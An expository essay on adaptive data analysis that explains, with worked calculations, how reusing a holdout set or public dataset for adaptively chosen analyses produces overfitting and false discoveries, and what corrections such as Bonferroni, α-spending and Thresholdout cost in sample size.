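# Why reusing a holdout set for adaptively chosen analyses leads to overfitting, and what data splitting costs in sample size

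## What makes an estimate from a sample valid

Data analysts use a sample, a finite set of data points, to learn about a population, the distribution from which the data came. A drug trial, for example, follows a few hundred patients to predict what the drug will do for everyone else who might take it. Results from a sample almost never match the population exactly, and statisticians have formulas for how far off they are likely to be. Those formulas assume that the analyst chose the question without looking at the data used to answer it. When analysts choose each question based on earlier results from the same data, their results can reflect chance patterns in the sample that don't hold in the population. This is called overfitting, and it can happen even with data that researchers set aside for checking their work, if they check often enough. The textbook remedy is to divide the data at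 random and use each piece once, which leaves fewer data points for each analysis.

### Holdout sets and queries

A classifier is a program that gives each input a label, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. A spam classifier's accuracy on the population is the share of all emails, seen and unseen, that it would label correctly. Nobody can observe that number, so it has to be estimated.

A classifier's accuracy on the emails used to build it is a poor guide to its accuracy on new ones. A program that stored every training email with its label would score 100% on those emails but might do no better than guessing on others. Practitioners therefore divide their data at random into a training set, which they use to fit the model, and a holdout set, which they use only to measure performance. When the measurement is for final reporting, the holdout set is usually called the test set. Hardt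 (2025) refers to this split in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* with the sentence "Machine learning turns on one simple trick."

Asking for a classifier's accuracy is an example of what computer scientists call a statistical query, or query for short. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) study these queries in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*. The analyst supplies a function that gives every possible data point a value between 0 and 1, and asks for the function's average over the population. An answer is valid if it is within a tolerance τ of the true average. For accuracy, the function is 1 on the emails the classifier labels correctly and 0 on the rest. Means of single attributes and correlations between attributes can also be written as queries, so most of what follows applies beyond classifiers. The obvious way to answer a query is to average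 the function over the n data points in hand, which for accuracy gives the score on the holdout set.

### One model, fixed in advance

A model's score on the holdout set is valid because the model is independent of the holdout data, as Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. This means the analyst would have ended up with the same model whichever data points had landed in the holdout set.

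*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) first fixes a classifier and only then considers the draw of the holdout points, and the proof depends on this order. With the classifier fixed, each holdout point yields a 1 if the classifier labels it correctly and a 0 otherwise. The points are independent, and each has the same chance of yielding a 1, which is the classifier's true accuracy. Scoring the classifier on n holdout points is therefore exactly like tossing a biased coin n times and recording the fraction of heads.

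How far can that fraction stray from the coin's true bias? Wassily Hoeffding published a general answer in 1963. In the form given in MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality*, if independent variables X₁, …, Xₙ each lie between limits aᵢ and bᵢ, the probability that their sum differs from its expected value by t or more is at most

2·exp(−2t² / Σ(bᵢ − aᵢ)²).

For scores of 0 and 1 every bᵢ − aᵢ is 1, so the sum in the exponent is n. An error of τ in the average is an error of nτ in the total. Substituting t = nτ gives

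P(error of τ or more) ≤ 2·exp(−2τ²n).

This expression does not depend on the classifier or the population. It holds for both spam filters and tumour detectors, provided that the holdout points are independent draws from the population of interest and that the analyst fixed the model before looking at them.

The failure probability β is the chance of an error larger than the tolerance τ. Solving for the tolerance gives τ = √(ln(2/β)/(2n)). With β = 5% and a holdout set of n = 10,000 points, τ is √(3.69/20,000), or 0.0136. The holdout set therefore estimates one fixed model's accuracy to within about 1.4 percentage points, with 95% confidence. If the model scores 87.0%, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from 85.6% to 88.4%. Halving the margin takes four times the data, because τ is proportional to 1/√n.

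Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that the 95% in a 95% confidence interval describes a long run of intervals, not any single one. On average, 95% of the intervals computed in valid applications will contain the truth, so the figure depends on the applications being valid.

A more familiar measure is the standard error, the typical amount by which an estimate varies from one random sample to the next. For an accuracy of p on n test points it is √(p(1−p)/n), and the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. Course notes from Oberlin College give the example of a classifier that is right on 70 of 100 test points, for which the interval runs from about 61% to 79%. With 10,000 test points and the same accuracy, the margin shrinks to 0.9 percentage points, compared with 1.4 from Hoeffding's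 inequality. Hoeffding's margin is wider because it doesn't use the estimated accuracy or a bell-curve approximation, and it has to cover the worst case, an accuracy of 50%, where scores vary most.

### A thousand models, fixed in advance

Suppose the analyst scores 1,000 candidate models on the same 10,000 data points. Each score has up to a 5% chance of being off by more than 1.4 percentage points, so some of them may well be. To compare the models, the analyst needs a tolerance that holds for all 1,000 scores at once.

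The tool for this is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. It requires no independence between the events, which is convenient, since models scored on the same data will tend to err together. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, a paper on machine learning competitions, combine it with Hoeffding's inequality. For m models fixed independently of the sample,

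P(any of the m errors exceeds τ) ≤ 2m·exp(−2τ²n).

Setting the right-hand side equal to β and solving for n gives the sample size that suffices:

n = ln(2m/β) / (2τ²).

The number of models appears only inside a logarithm. With n = 10,000 and β = 5%, going from one model to 1,000 widens the margin from about 1.4 points to about 2.3. The table gives the margin for several values of m and the sample size needed to keep every error within one point.

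| Models fixed in advance (m) | Margin with n = 10,000 | n needed for a margin of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 points | 18,400 |
| 10 | 1.7 points | 30,000 |
| 100 | 2.0 points | 41,500 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 points | 53,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.0 points | 87,500 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of models requires the same number of extra data points, about 11,500. The number of questions that a sample can answer therefore grows exponentially with its size, as Dwork and colleagues point out in the 2014 paper. This growth comes from Hoeffding's bound on a single model. A modest increase in n makes each separate failure so improbable that the sum of the failure probabilities stays small even for a great many models.

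The margin also holds if the analyst scores all 1,000 models and reports only the best. The best score will tend to overstate that model's accuracy. If all 1,000 models guessed at random, each with a true accuracy of 50%, the top score on 10,000 points would typically be near 51.6%. But the 2.3-point margin holds for every model on the list simultaneously, so it holds for whichever one scores best. The analyst must still calculate the margin with m = 1,000, not m = 1, when reporting only one model.

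No method can avoid the logarithm in general. Blum and Hardt prove that there are sets of k classifiers, fixed ahead of time, for which no estimator can track the best true score with a worst-case error smaller than the order of √(log k/n). In particular cases, though, a sample can support many more models than the formula above suggests. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) considered the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a widely used image-classification benchmark. They asked how many models a user could score with a 95% probability that every result is within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound together give about 550. Mania and colleagues kept the union bound but computed the error probabilities numerically for models with 75.6% accuracy, the average among 66 real ImageNet models,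 and got 257,397. The formula is therefore safe for planning but often very pessimistic. The union bound adds to the pessimism when models are similar, because it counts their shared errors repeatedly.

### The same arithmetic for hypothesis tests

Scientists more often ask whether an effect exists than how large an average is, and asking many questions creates the same problem there, under different names. A test yields a P value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no effect and every other assumption of the test held. The significance level is the cut-off, usually 0.05, at or below which the researcher declares an effect. It equals the chance of declaring an effect when there is none. Greenland and colleagues stress that the researcher should fix this cut-off in advance as part of the design, whereas the P value is calculated from the data.

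In the Google Research blog post *The reusable holdout*, Hardt (2015) describes an XKCD cartoon in which scientists test one colour of jelly bean after another for a link with acne until a colour passes at the 0.05 level. With 20 independent tests and no real link, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The Bonferroni correction uses the union bound to limit the overall chance of a false alarm across m tests to 5% by setting the level of each test at 0.05/m. For 20 colours, the cut-off is 0.0025.

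A Bonferroni correction reduces a test's power, the probability that it detects a real effect of a given size. Suppose a classifier's true accuracy on a balanced yes-or-no task is 51.5%, and we test whether it differs from chance. With 10,000 points, a single test at the 0.05 level has a power of about 85%. If it is one of 1,000 tests under the correction, its power drops to about 15%, and getting back to 85% takes roughly 29,000 points, nearly three times as many. The required sample size therefore grows much more slowly than the number of tests.

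### Adaptivity, and the step it removes

Everything so far assumed that the questions were fixed before anyone consulted the holdout set, which is seldom true in practice. An analysis is adaptive when the analyst chooses it after seeing earlier results computed on the same data. For example, a researcher scores a model, sees that it did badly on short emails, changes it and scores it again. Dwork and colleagues (2015) describe this process as a chain of steps A₁ → A₂ → … → Aₘ, in which each step receives the same dataset and the outputs of all earlier steps. A step can include human judgement, so the analysis is adaptive if a score changes what the researcher does next, even if no software made the choice. Statisticians study a closely related concern called "inference after selection", which the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) mentions alongside adaptivity.

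Adaptivity is distinct from the number of queries, and Dwork and colleagues (2014) count it in rounds. A round is a point at which the analyst uses earlier answers to choose new queries. Queries chosen at the same point don't depend on one another's answers. An engineer who lists 1,000 model settings and then scores them all has asked 1,000 queries with no rounds of adaptivity. If she then builds and scores one more model based on the most promising settings, she has asked 1,001 queries with one round. If she had instead redesigned the model after each score, her first 1,000 queries would have involved 999 rounds.

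In that last case, the earlier argument fails because it assumes the model was fixed before the holdout points were drawn. An adaptive analyst draws the points first, looks at scores that depend on them, and then chooses the model. As *Sequential Nature of Recommender Systems Disrupts the Evaluation Process* (2022) explains, the new model is a function of all the samples in the test set, so its losses on those samples are no longer independent of one another. The losses can no longer be treated like coin tosses, and without independence there is no Hoeffding bound to put into the sum. The union bound itself still holds, since it applies to any events.

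Suppose a holdout set has 10,000 labels, each a fair coin flip that no model can predict. A list of guesses written before seeing the labels has a 1 in 2^10,000 chance of being entirely correct. A list copied from the labels is certain to score 100%, but it is no better at predicting a new label. Hoeffding's inequality still holds. For each fixed list, only a tiny fraction of possible holdout sets would give a badly misleading score. But the misleading sets differ from list to list, so a person who has seen the holdout set can pick a list for which that set gives a misleading score.

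Classical tests depend on the same condition. Greenland and colleagues list the assumptions behind every P value, including that the researcher did not use intermediate results to choose which analyses to present.

An estimate without the guarantee can still be accurate, and some adaptive analyses keep the guarantee. Suppose the engineer scores models one at a time and uses each score to choose the next, but picks only from the 1,000 settings she wrote down at the start. The union bound covers the entire list, so every score she sees is still within 2.3 points of the truth, with the same 95% confidence, whatever order she goes in. Learning theory extends this protection to some infinite families of models, using measures of a family's richness such as the VC dimension. Dwork and colleagues note that with enough data for the whole family, it makes no difference whether the analyst chooses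 within it adaptively. The difficulty arises when the analyst may build any model in response to the last score and could not have written the list in advance.

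## How a sequence of analyses drifts away from the population

Any average computed from a sample equals the population value plus a chance error. If the analyst fixed the question in advance, that error averages out to zero over all the samples she might have drawn. When she uses one answer to choose the next question, the error in the first answer affects the choice, and the error in the second answer no longer averages out to zero.

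Suppose half of all emails are spam, and emails containing the word "Tuesday" are as likely to be spam as any others. A holdout set contains 400 emails with that word, and by chance 212 of them, or 53%, are spam. After seeing this share, an analyst adds a rule to her filter that marks every "Tuesday" email as spam. The rule is right for 53% of the same 400 emails, but it would be right for only 50% of new ones. If 188 of the 400 had been spam instead, she would have written the opposite rule, which would also have scored 53%. Because she chooses the rule after seeing the data, a chance error in either direction raises her score. Averaged over many possible holdout sets, a rule chosen this way scores about 52% on the emails used to choose it.

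When analysts use earlier results to choose their next analysis, their choices tend to follow the sample's errors. This happens because they look for high scores, strong correlations and low P values, all of which chance errors can produce. Letting the data influence the choice need not do much harm by itself. An analyst who chose her next question by the last decimal place of her previous answer would rarely be misled.

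### Why a guarantee for every fixed question is not enough

Dwork and colleagues describe adaptive analysis as a chain of steps A₁ → A₂ → … → Aₘ. Each step is reliable on fresh data, meaning that for every fixed list of earlier outputs y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, step Aᵢ gives a valid result with probability at least 1 − βᵢ over the random draw of the dataset S. But in a real analysis, Aᵢ receives outputs Y₁, …, Yᵢ₋₁ that the earlier steps computed from S itself, so the guarantee no longer applies.

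Suppose the first answer can lead the analyst to any of 20 second questions. Each question is misleading on 5% of possible samples, and no sample is misleading for more than one question. An analyst who picks a question before seeing the data is misled 5% of the time. But every sample is misleading for exactly one question, and if the first answer always leads the analyst to that question, she is misled every time. This is consistent with the union bound, which limits her chance of being misled to at most 20 × 5%, or 100%.

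Few analysts are that unlucky. An analysis drifts further from the population the more questions the data could have led the analyst to ask, and the more closely the choice among them follows the sample's errors.

### A strong signal from pure noise

An appendix to the 2014 paper by Dwork and colleagues gives an example in which an ordinary-looking analysis follows those errors closely. The dataset has n data points, each with d attributes drawn independently from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The analyst wants a weighted sum of the attributes whose population average is as large as possible. The squares of the weights must sum to 1 so that she can't raise the average by using bigger weights. Every attribute averages zero in the population, so every weighted sum does too.

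The analyst doesn't know this, and takes two steps:

1. For each attribute i, she asks for the sample mean x̄ᵢ and notes its sign sᵢ, which is +1 or −1.
2. She gives attribute i the weight sᵢ/√d and asks for the sample average of the weighted sum.

Multiplying a number by its own sign gives its absolute value, so the second answer is

(1/√d) · Σ sᵢx̄ᵢ = (1/√d) · Σ |x̄ᵢ|.

Errors that would normally cancel now all add up. Each x̄ᵢ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n, and the expected absolute value of such a variable is √(2/(πn)). With d terms in the sum, the expected answer is

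(1/√d) · d · √(2/(πn)) = √(2d/(πn)).

For d = 100 and n = 1,000, this comes to about 0.25, while the true value is zero. The standard error for a weighted sum fixed in advance is 1/√1,000, or 0.032, so the false signal is about eight standard errors above zero. A standard test would give it a P value below one in 100 trillion. Most samples would produce a similar false signal, because it varies by only about 0.02 from one sample to the next. On a fresh sample of the same size, the same weights would give an average within a few hundredths of zero.

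The analyst asked 101 queries with a single round of adaptivity. The first 100 answers were all reasonable, with typical errors of about 0.03. Only the last answer was badly wrong, because she built that query from the errors in the first 100 answers.

An analyst could instead write down d unrelated weighted sums in advance, ask for all their averages, and report the highest. Her best result would also look better than it is, but it would be only about √(2 ln d) standard errors above zero. The table compares the two false signals.

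| d | Best of d sums fixed in advance | d signs combined into one sum |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 standard errors | 2.5 standard errors |
| 100 | 3.0 standard errors | 8.0 standard errors |
| 1,000 | 3.7 standard errors | 25 standard errors |
| 10,000 | 4.3 standard errors | 80 standard errors |

With d = 10,000, keeping the false signal below 0.1 takes about 1,800 data points for the analyst who fixed her sums in advance and about 637,000 for the one who combined signs. The required sample grows with the logarithm of d in the first case and in proportion to d in the second.

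Dwork and colleagues observe that this proportional growth is inherent in answering adaptive queries with plain sample averages. They cite Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim, who showed that an analyst can reconstruct nearly all of a dataset from a number of averages proportional to its size. The analyst can choose all of those queries in advance. Once the analyst knows the data, one more query can give an answer far from the population value. The sign example needs no such deliberate attack. Its attributes can fall outside the range from 0 to 1 that queries require, but cutting off extreme values and rescaling the rest fixes this and changes the result only by a logarithmic factor.

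### Three sources of error

Adaptive dependence often occurs alongside two older problems and is easy to confuse with them. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the three for AI agents that repeatedly modify themselves and keep the changes that score better on a fixed set of evaluation tasks.

- **Selection.** Choosing the best of several candidates favours those that chance has flattered.
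- **Repeated testing.** The more tests an analyst runs, the more likely it is that at least one gives a false alarm.
- **Adaptive dependence.** The analyst designs later candidates in response to earlier results and then tests them on the same data.

Selection and repeated testing would cause errors even if every round used fresh data, and ordinary multiple-testing corrections such as Bonferroni's handle both. Adaptive dependence arises only when analysts reuse data, and those corrections generally do not account for it.

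In the sign example, a Bonferroni correction for the 101 queries the analyst asked would require a result about 3.5 standard errors from zero, and her false signal, at 8 standard errors, would pass. But the first 100 answers could have produced any of 2¹⁰⁰ patterns of signs, each leading to a different final question. Correcting for all of those would require nearly 12 standard errors, and the false signal would fail. The correction therefore works if it covers every question the data could have prompted, including those the analyst never asked. In most research nobody can list those questions, so the correction can't be calculated.

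In practice an ordinary correction may still do well. Sun and colleagues had a language model propose up to eight changes to a classifier in each of 200 rounds, and they counted an accepted change as false if it brought no improvement on 50,000 separate examples. A simple rule accepted the change with the largest gain on a reused evaluation set of 2,000 examples. Over 30 runs it accepted about 390 changes, of which 75 were false. A Bonferroni-style rule, which divided the 5% error allowance among all 1,600 possible comparisons, accepted no false changes, although no theorem guarantees that result. It was also very cautious, accepting 1.3 changes per run and improving accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, compared with 7.0 for the simple rule. With 10,000 evaluation examples, the Bonferroni-style rule improved accuracy by 6.9 percentage points and the simple rule by 7.2. The experiment can't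 show how many of the 75 false changes came from adaptive dependence, because the simple rule controlled none of the three sources.

### Freedman's paradox

Statisticians knew of the problem long before machine learning benchmarks existed. In 1983, David Freedman published a simulation of a common practice in regression, which models an outcome as a weighted sum of explanatory variables. Researchers with many variables often fit a model with all of them, drop those that look unimportant, and refit the model with the rest on the same data. Hardt gives the example of explaining blood pressure with hundreds of measures of diet.

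Freedman filled a table of 100 rows and 51 columns with independent random numbers, so no real relationship existed between the columns. He used one column as the outcome and the other 50 as explanatory variables, and repeated the exercise 10 times. In the statistics blog post *Freedman's paradox*, Alexej (2017) repeated it 1,000 times, keeping the variables with P values below 0.25 after the first fit.

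In the first fit, the 50 variables accounted for half the variation in the outcome on average. Fifty columns of noise will do this with 100 rows, and the F-test, a standard check of a whole regression against chance, takes it into account. The average P value was 0.50, as expected when the variables are unrelated to the outcome. Screening typically left about a dozen variables, and the second fit still accounted for 31% of the variation, whereas a dozen noise variables chosen in advance would account for about 12%. The F-test doesn't adjust for the selection of these variables from the original 50, so its average P value fell to 0.011. Freedman warned that uncritical use of standard methods would produce "models that appear to have a lot of explanatory power".

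Confidence intervals fail in the same way. Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2009), in *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox*, ran a smaller version with 40 rows and 20 explanatory variables. They used stepwise selection, which adds and removes variables one at a time according to their P values, with a cut-off of 0.15. For the variables that survived, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value, zero, only 41.9% of the time. With a cut-off of 0.05, coverage would be 0%, because a variable would survive only if its 95% interval excluded zero.

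Screening also distorts real effects. When Lukacs and colleagues included a variable with a true slope of 0.05, the average estimate under stepwise selection was 0.168, more than three times the true value. A weak effect passes the screen mainly in samples that exaggerate it. Their alternative averages the estimates from all candidate models, giving more weight to those that the data support better. It restored coverage to about 95% for the noise variables and brought the average estimate of the weak slope down to 0.031, which is closer to the true value but somewhat low. The method needs a list of candidate models, so it doesn't help an analyst who invents new ones as she goes.

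### One test, many possible tests

Freedman's analyst at least knows that she screened 50 variables. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) argue that a researcher who runs only one test can have the same problem without noticing it. They distinguish four ways of arriving at a test result from data y, where φ stands for all the choices that go into an analysis, such as which participants to exclude and which groups to compare:

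| Procedure | Notation |
|---|---|
| A single standard test | T(y) |
| One test, with its details fixed in advance | T(y; φ) |
| One test, with its details chosen in the light of the data | T(y; φ(y)) |
| Many tests, with the best one reported | T(y; φ_best(y)) |

People usually call the last procedure "fishing" or "p-hacking". Gelman and Loken think that most researchers with doubtful findings have instead run a single test whose details depended on the data. When accused of fishing, these researchers truthfully reply that they ran only one analysis, but they wrongly conclude from this that their P value is sound.

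One of their examples is a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a maths problem when its setting suits their politics, health care for Democrats and the military for Republicans. If the pattern appears only among men, the researcher can explain that men are more ideological, and if it appears only among women, that women are more sensitive to context. Either comparison would seem natural to her once she had seen the data.

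Suppose there is no real effect, and an analyst looks at a chart of both sexes and tests only the one with the clearer difference. Her chance of a false alarm at the 0.05 level is 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10%, the same as if she had tested both and reported the better result. A Bonferroni correction for the number of tests she ran would leave the threshold at 0.05, because she ran only one.

Gelman and Loken argue that researchers can be criticised for tests they never ran, though this may seem unfair. They reason that a P value concerns data that never occurred, so it depends on what the researcher would have done with such data.

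In 2013 Beall and Tracy reported that women at peak fertility were three times as likely to wear red or pink. They responded to criticism by saying that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis, drawn from earlier work. Gelman and Loken accept this, but point out that one scientific hypothesis can correspond to many statistical ones. A pattern in red alone or in pink alone would also have fitted the theory. Beall and Tracy compared days 6–14 of the menstrual cycle with all other days, while a study of the cycle and voting, published in the same journal that year, compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and left out the rest. Neither team had registered its choices in advance.

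This argument shows that the published P values lack their usual justification, but it can't show how far off they are, because nobody can observe what the researchers would have done with other data. Gelman and Loken add that the problem would matter much less with large effects, large samples and precise measurements. The studies they discuss had small samples and noisy measurements, so chance patterns could easily look like substantial effects.

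### Datasets shared between research teams

Many fields now publish their data, so several teams may analyze the same dataset, and each usually corrects only for its own tests. *Dataset decay and the problem of sequential analyses on open datasets* (Thompson, Wright and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example. A researcher runs two tests on a dataset and gets P values of 0.001 and 0.04. A Bonferroni correction lowers the cut-off from 0.05 to 0.025, so she reports one finding. If two researchers each run one of the tests, neither makes a correction, and the same data yield two findings.

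Statisticians call a set of tests that share one error allowance a family, and they have long disagreed about where a family ends. One could argue that separate studies are separate families, each with its own allowance. Thompson and colleagues don't try to settle the general question, but they argue that a new author or a later date isn't enough to start a new family. Otherwise researchers could avoid corrections by waiting between tests or giving each test to a different colleague.

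One study used data from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection of brain scans and behavioural measurements, to test 182 behavioural measures against the thickness of 68 regions of the cortex. Correcting for all 12,376 tests at once left 2 significant findings. The researchers then treated each behavioural measure as a separate study that corrected only for its own 68 tests. This produced 30 significant findings with a Bonferroni correction and 44 with a more lenient one, and about 30 of the 182 hypothetical studies had at least one significant finding.

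Thompson and colleagues assume that the two overall corrections strike a good balance, and so treat the increase as false positives. That may be too pessimistic. If no behavioural measure were linked to cortical thickness, about 9 of the 182 studies (5%) should report a finding by chance, well below 30. Some of the additional findings may therefore be real effects that the stricter correction missed. The behavioural measures may also be correlated, which would tend to make false positives cluster.

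The paper compares three rules for tightening the cut-off as researchers run more tests on a dataset. Two of them give the dataset a fixed error budget at the start, here 0.05, and each test uses up part of it. The table shows the average number of findings under each rule in the brain data when the studies came in random order. The overall correction gave 2 findings.

| Rule | Cut-off for each new test | Average findings |
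|---|---|---|
| α-spending | Half the remaining budget | 0.3 |
| α-investing | Half the current budget, which grows after each significant result | 0.5 |
| α-debt | 0.05 divided by the number of tests so far, including this one | 2.8 |

Each rule has a drawback. Under α-spending, the first team has to use a cut-off of 0.025 instead of 0.05, which gives it a reason not to share its data. By the tenth test the cut-off is about 0.00005, so later teams can detect only very strong effects, and earlier users have a reason to keep others out. Slower spending would delay this but not prevent it. Under α-investing, the first team doesn't have to lose out, but someone has to record the result of every test in order. Researchers often leave null results unpublished, and recording only the successes would make the budget grow and the cut-offs too lenient. α-debt needs only a count of earlier tests, and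 even an underestimate is better than no correction. But the overall risk of a false alarm slowly rises under this rule, and after 100 tests the cut-offs add up to 0.26.

All three rules account for repeated testing, but they can still fail under adaptive dependence. A cut-off of 0.001 limits false alarms to one in a thousand only if the P value is valid. The P value may be invalid if a team chose its hypothesis because of a pattern that an earlier paper found in the same data. Dwork and colleagues raise this objection to sequential procedures in general, which assume that each test keeps its statistical properties whatever the earlier outcomes. Thompson and colleagues recognise that earlier findings may guide later users, and recommend confirming results on independent samples.

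Heavy reuse is common in some fields. *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* examined 95 papers on diagnosing schizophrenia from recordings of brain activity, and 43 of them used the same open dataset. It raises dataset decay as a concern but notes that its data don't directly show it. *OpenML*, a ten-year review of a platform for sharing machine learning datasets, warns that constant reuse might cause adaptive overfitting, although its authors know of no documented case. Documenting one would require fresh data from the same population, because a score on the reused data doesn't show how much of it is due to chance.

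## How a hidden holdout set is overfitted through its scores

Many competitions and benchmarks keep their holdout data hidden and release only scores. On Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, entrants download the test inputs without the labels and submit predictions, and the site reports how accurate they are. Entrants can't train on the labels, but every score depends on them, so an entrant who uses one score to choose her next submission is using information about the hidden data.

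Suppose the hidden set has 10,000 yes-or-no labels and the site reports exact accuracy. An entrant submits an arbitrary list of guesses, then changes the first guess and submits again. Her score rises by 0.01 percentage points if the new guess is right and falls by the same amount if the old one was. She repeats this for every other guess, and after 10,001 submissions she knows all the hidden labels.

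*Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) describes repeated scoring on a fixed test set as a slow information leak. Its example is the ARC Prize, a competition on abstract reasoning puzzles. By 2024 the organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and they acknowledged a risk of overfitting. Each score was an opportunity to overfit, but it contributed to overfitting only if it influenced a later entry, so the count does not measure how much overfitting occurred.

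### Leakage through scores and contamination

Contamination, a separate problem, also inflates test results. It happens when test examples enter a model's training data, for instance when a developer trains a language model on web pages that contain the test questions and their answers. Allouah and Duchi (2026) point out in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that reuse remains a problem even when the test set is hidden and uncontaminated.

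Keeping the test set secret protects against contamination but not against leakage through scores, because leaked information enters through the developer's decisions. For the same reason, searching the training data for test examples can sometimes reveal contamination but can't reveal leakage. Contamination can inflate a model's score on its first submission, whereas leakage can affect only later submissions, once the developer has scores to respond to.

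### A 63% score on random labels

In their 2015 paper, Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst who appears to use a holdout set carefully. They generated 20,000 data points and split them at random into a training set and a holdout set of n = 10,000 each. Every point had d = 10,000 attributes, drawn independently from the standard normal distribution, and a label of +1 or −1 chosen by a fair coin flip. No classifier can predict such labels with a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst doesn't know this, and builds a classifier in four steps:

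1. She computes each attribute's correlation with the label, once on the training set and once on the holdout set.
2. She keeps an attribute only if the two correlations have the same sign and both are at least 1/√n, or 0.01, in size. This is one standard deviation for an attribute with no real link to the label.
3. From the attributes that pass, she selects the k with the largest training correlations.
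4. She gives each selected attribute a weight of +1 or −1, according to the sign of its training correlation, and predicts the label from the sign of the weighted sum.

With k = 500, the classifier's accuracy averaged above 63% over 100 runs on both the training set and the holdout set, but it did no better than chance on fresh data. Practitioners usually look for overfitting by checking whether a model does much better on the training set than on the holdout set. That check would have missed the overfitting here because the two scores agreed. The holdout score was wrong by 13 percentage points, while the 95% margin for a model fixed in advance is 1.4 percentage points with 10,000 data points.

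The size of the error follows from the selection rule. A useless attribute has a 32% chance of a training correlation larger than 0.01 in either direction, and a 16% chance of a holdout correlation that exceeds 0.01 in the same direction. About 5% of the attributes therefore pass by luck, or roughly 500 of the 10,000, so an analyst who selects 500 takes nearly all of them. Their holdout correlations average about 0.0153 in the direction of their weights. For a typical holdout point, the weighted sum multiplied by the label has a mean of 500 × 0.0153, or 7.6, and a standard deviation of √500, or 22.4. The prediction is right when this product is positive, which has probability

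Φ(7.6/22.4) = Φ(0.34) ≈ 63%,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

If the analyst had selected her 500 attributes from the training set alone, her classifier would have scored about 50% on the holdout set, revealing that it was useless. The holdout check in step 2, which she added as a precaution, spoiled the final measurement. She didn't need to see any holdout data for this to happen, because step 2 requires only a yes or no for each attribute. A website could have kept every holdout record secret, answered her 10,000 questions with "confirmed" or "not confirmed", and produced the same false score.

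Dwork and colleagues also ran a version in which 20 of the attributes had a weak but real link to the label, with a correlation of about 0.06 each. A calculation from these settings suggests that reuse can lead to a worse model as well as a false score. A classifier using only the 20 real attributes would be about 61% accurate on new data. Expanding it to 500 attributes by the same four steps would raise its holdout accuracy to about 65% but lower its true accuracy to about 52%, because the 480 useless attributes would outweigh the real ones. An analyst who trusted the holdout score would choose the larger classifier. Overfitting disappeared in both versions when the Thresholdout algorithm added noise to the answers computed from the holdout set.

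### Why cross-validation and the bootstrap don't help

Dwork and colleagues note that checking the correlations with cross-validation or the bootstrap, two standard techniques for getting more out of limited data, would still lead to overfitting in their simulation. The analyst would still be using the same data to choose the attributes and to test the final classifier. In cross-validation, an analyst divides the data into, say, ten parts, fits a model on nine, scores it on the tenth, and repeats this until every part has served as the test. The bootstrap estimates how much a result varies by drawing many new samples, with replacement, from the existing data.

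The "Tuesday" rule scored 53% on the 400 emails used to choose it. If the analyst divides those emails into ten parts and scores the rule on each, the average is still 53%. Bootstrap samples also average 53%, since they vary around the figure in her sample. Both techniques reuse the same emails, so the chance excess of spam remains in the data.

Cross-validation works if the analyst repeats the entire procedure, including the choice of attributes, in each of the ten rounds without using the part reserved for testing. In the random-label simulation this would give about 50%, the correct answer. But it requires a procedure that a computer can rerun from the beginning, which rules out most human judgement. It also protects only the first result, because if the analyst redesigns her procedure after a disappointing score, the next score comes from data that influenced the design.

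A competition organiser can't use this approach anyway. Blum and Hardt point out that entrants submit only a list of labels, so the organiser has no learning algorithm to retrain on a different split. The bootstrap estimate of a list's accuracy is its average accuracy on the holdout set, which the leaderboard already reports.

### Climbing a leaderboard with random guesses

Blum and Hardt describe a way to get a high score on a leaderboard without a training set or any knowledge of the subject. A slightly stronger version is easier to analyse. An entrant faces n hidden yes-or-no labels and proceeds as follows:

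1. She submits k lists of random guesses and records their scores.
2. She reverses every guess in any list that scored below 50%, which turns a score of 49.4% into 50.6%.
3. For each data point, she takes the majority vote of the k lists, and submits the result.

If a right guess counts as +1 and a wrong one as −1, the average over a random list has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n, like the attribute means in the earlier sign example. Reversing the lists with negative averages replaces each average with its absolute value, whose expected value is again √(2/(πn)). With n = 10,000 this is 0.008, so after step 2 a list is right on 50.4% of the holdout points on average.

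At any one holdout point, the k votes are independent of one another. Each has a mean of √(2/(πn)) and a standard deviation very close to 1. Their sum therefore has a mean of k√(2/(πn)) and a standard deviation of √k. The majority is right when the sum is positive, so the expected accuracy on the holdout set is

Φ(k√(2/(πn)) / √k) = Φ(√(2k/(πn))).

For n = 10,000 and k = 1,000, this is Φ(0.25), or about 60%. The table compares it with the best score among the original random lists.

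| Random lists submitted (k) | Best single list | Majority vote | Majority vote on fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.3% | 53.2% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 51.6% | 60.0% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 78.8% | 50% |
| 100,000 | 52.2% | 99.4% | 50% |

The entrant wrote all the random lists before seeing a score, so only her final submission is adaptive. The scores gave her no information about data outside the holdout set, so the votes there are still random guesses.

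The error depends on the ratio of k to n, so the bias shrinks as the holdout set grows if the number of submissions stays fixed. With 1,000 lists and a million holdout points, the majority vote would score only about 51%. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) is right that each adaptive decision transfers information from the evaluation set into the model regardless of sample size, but its claim that the resulting bias doesn't shrink as the sample grows does not hold here.

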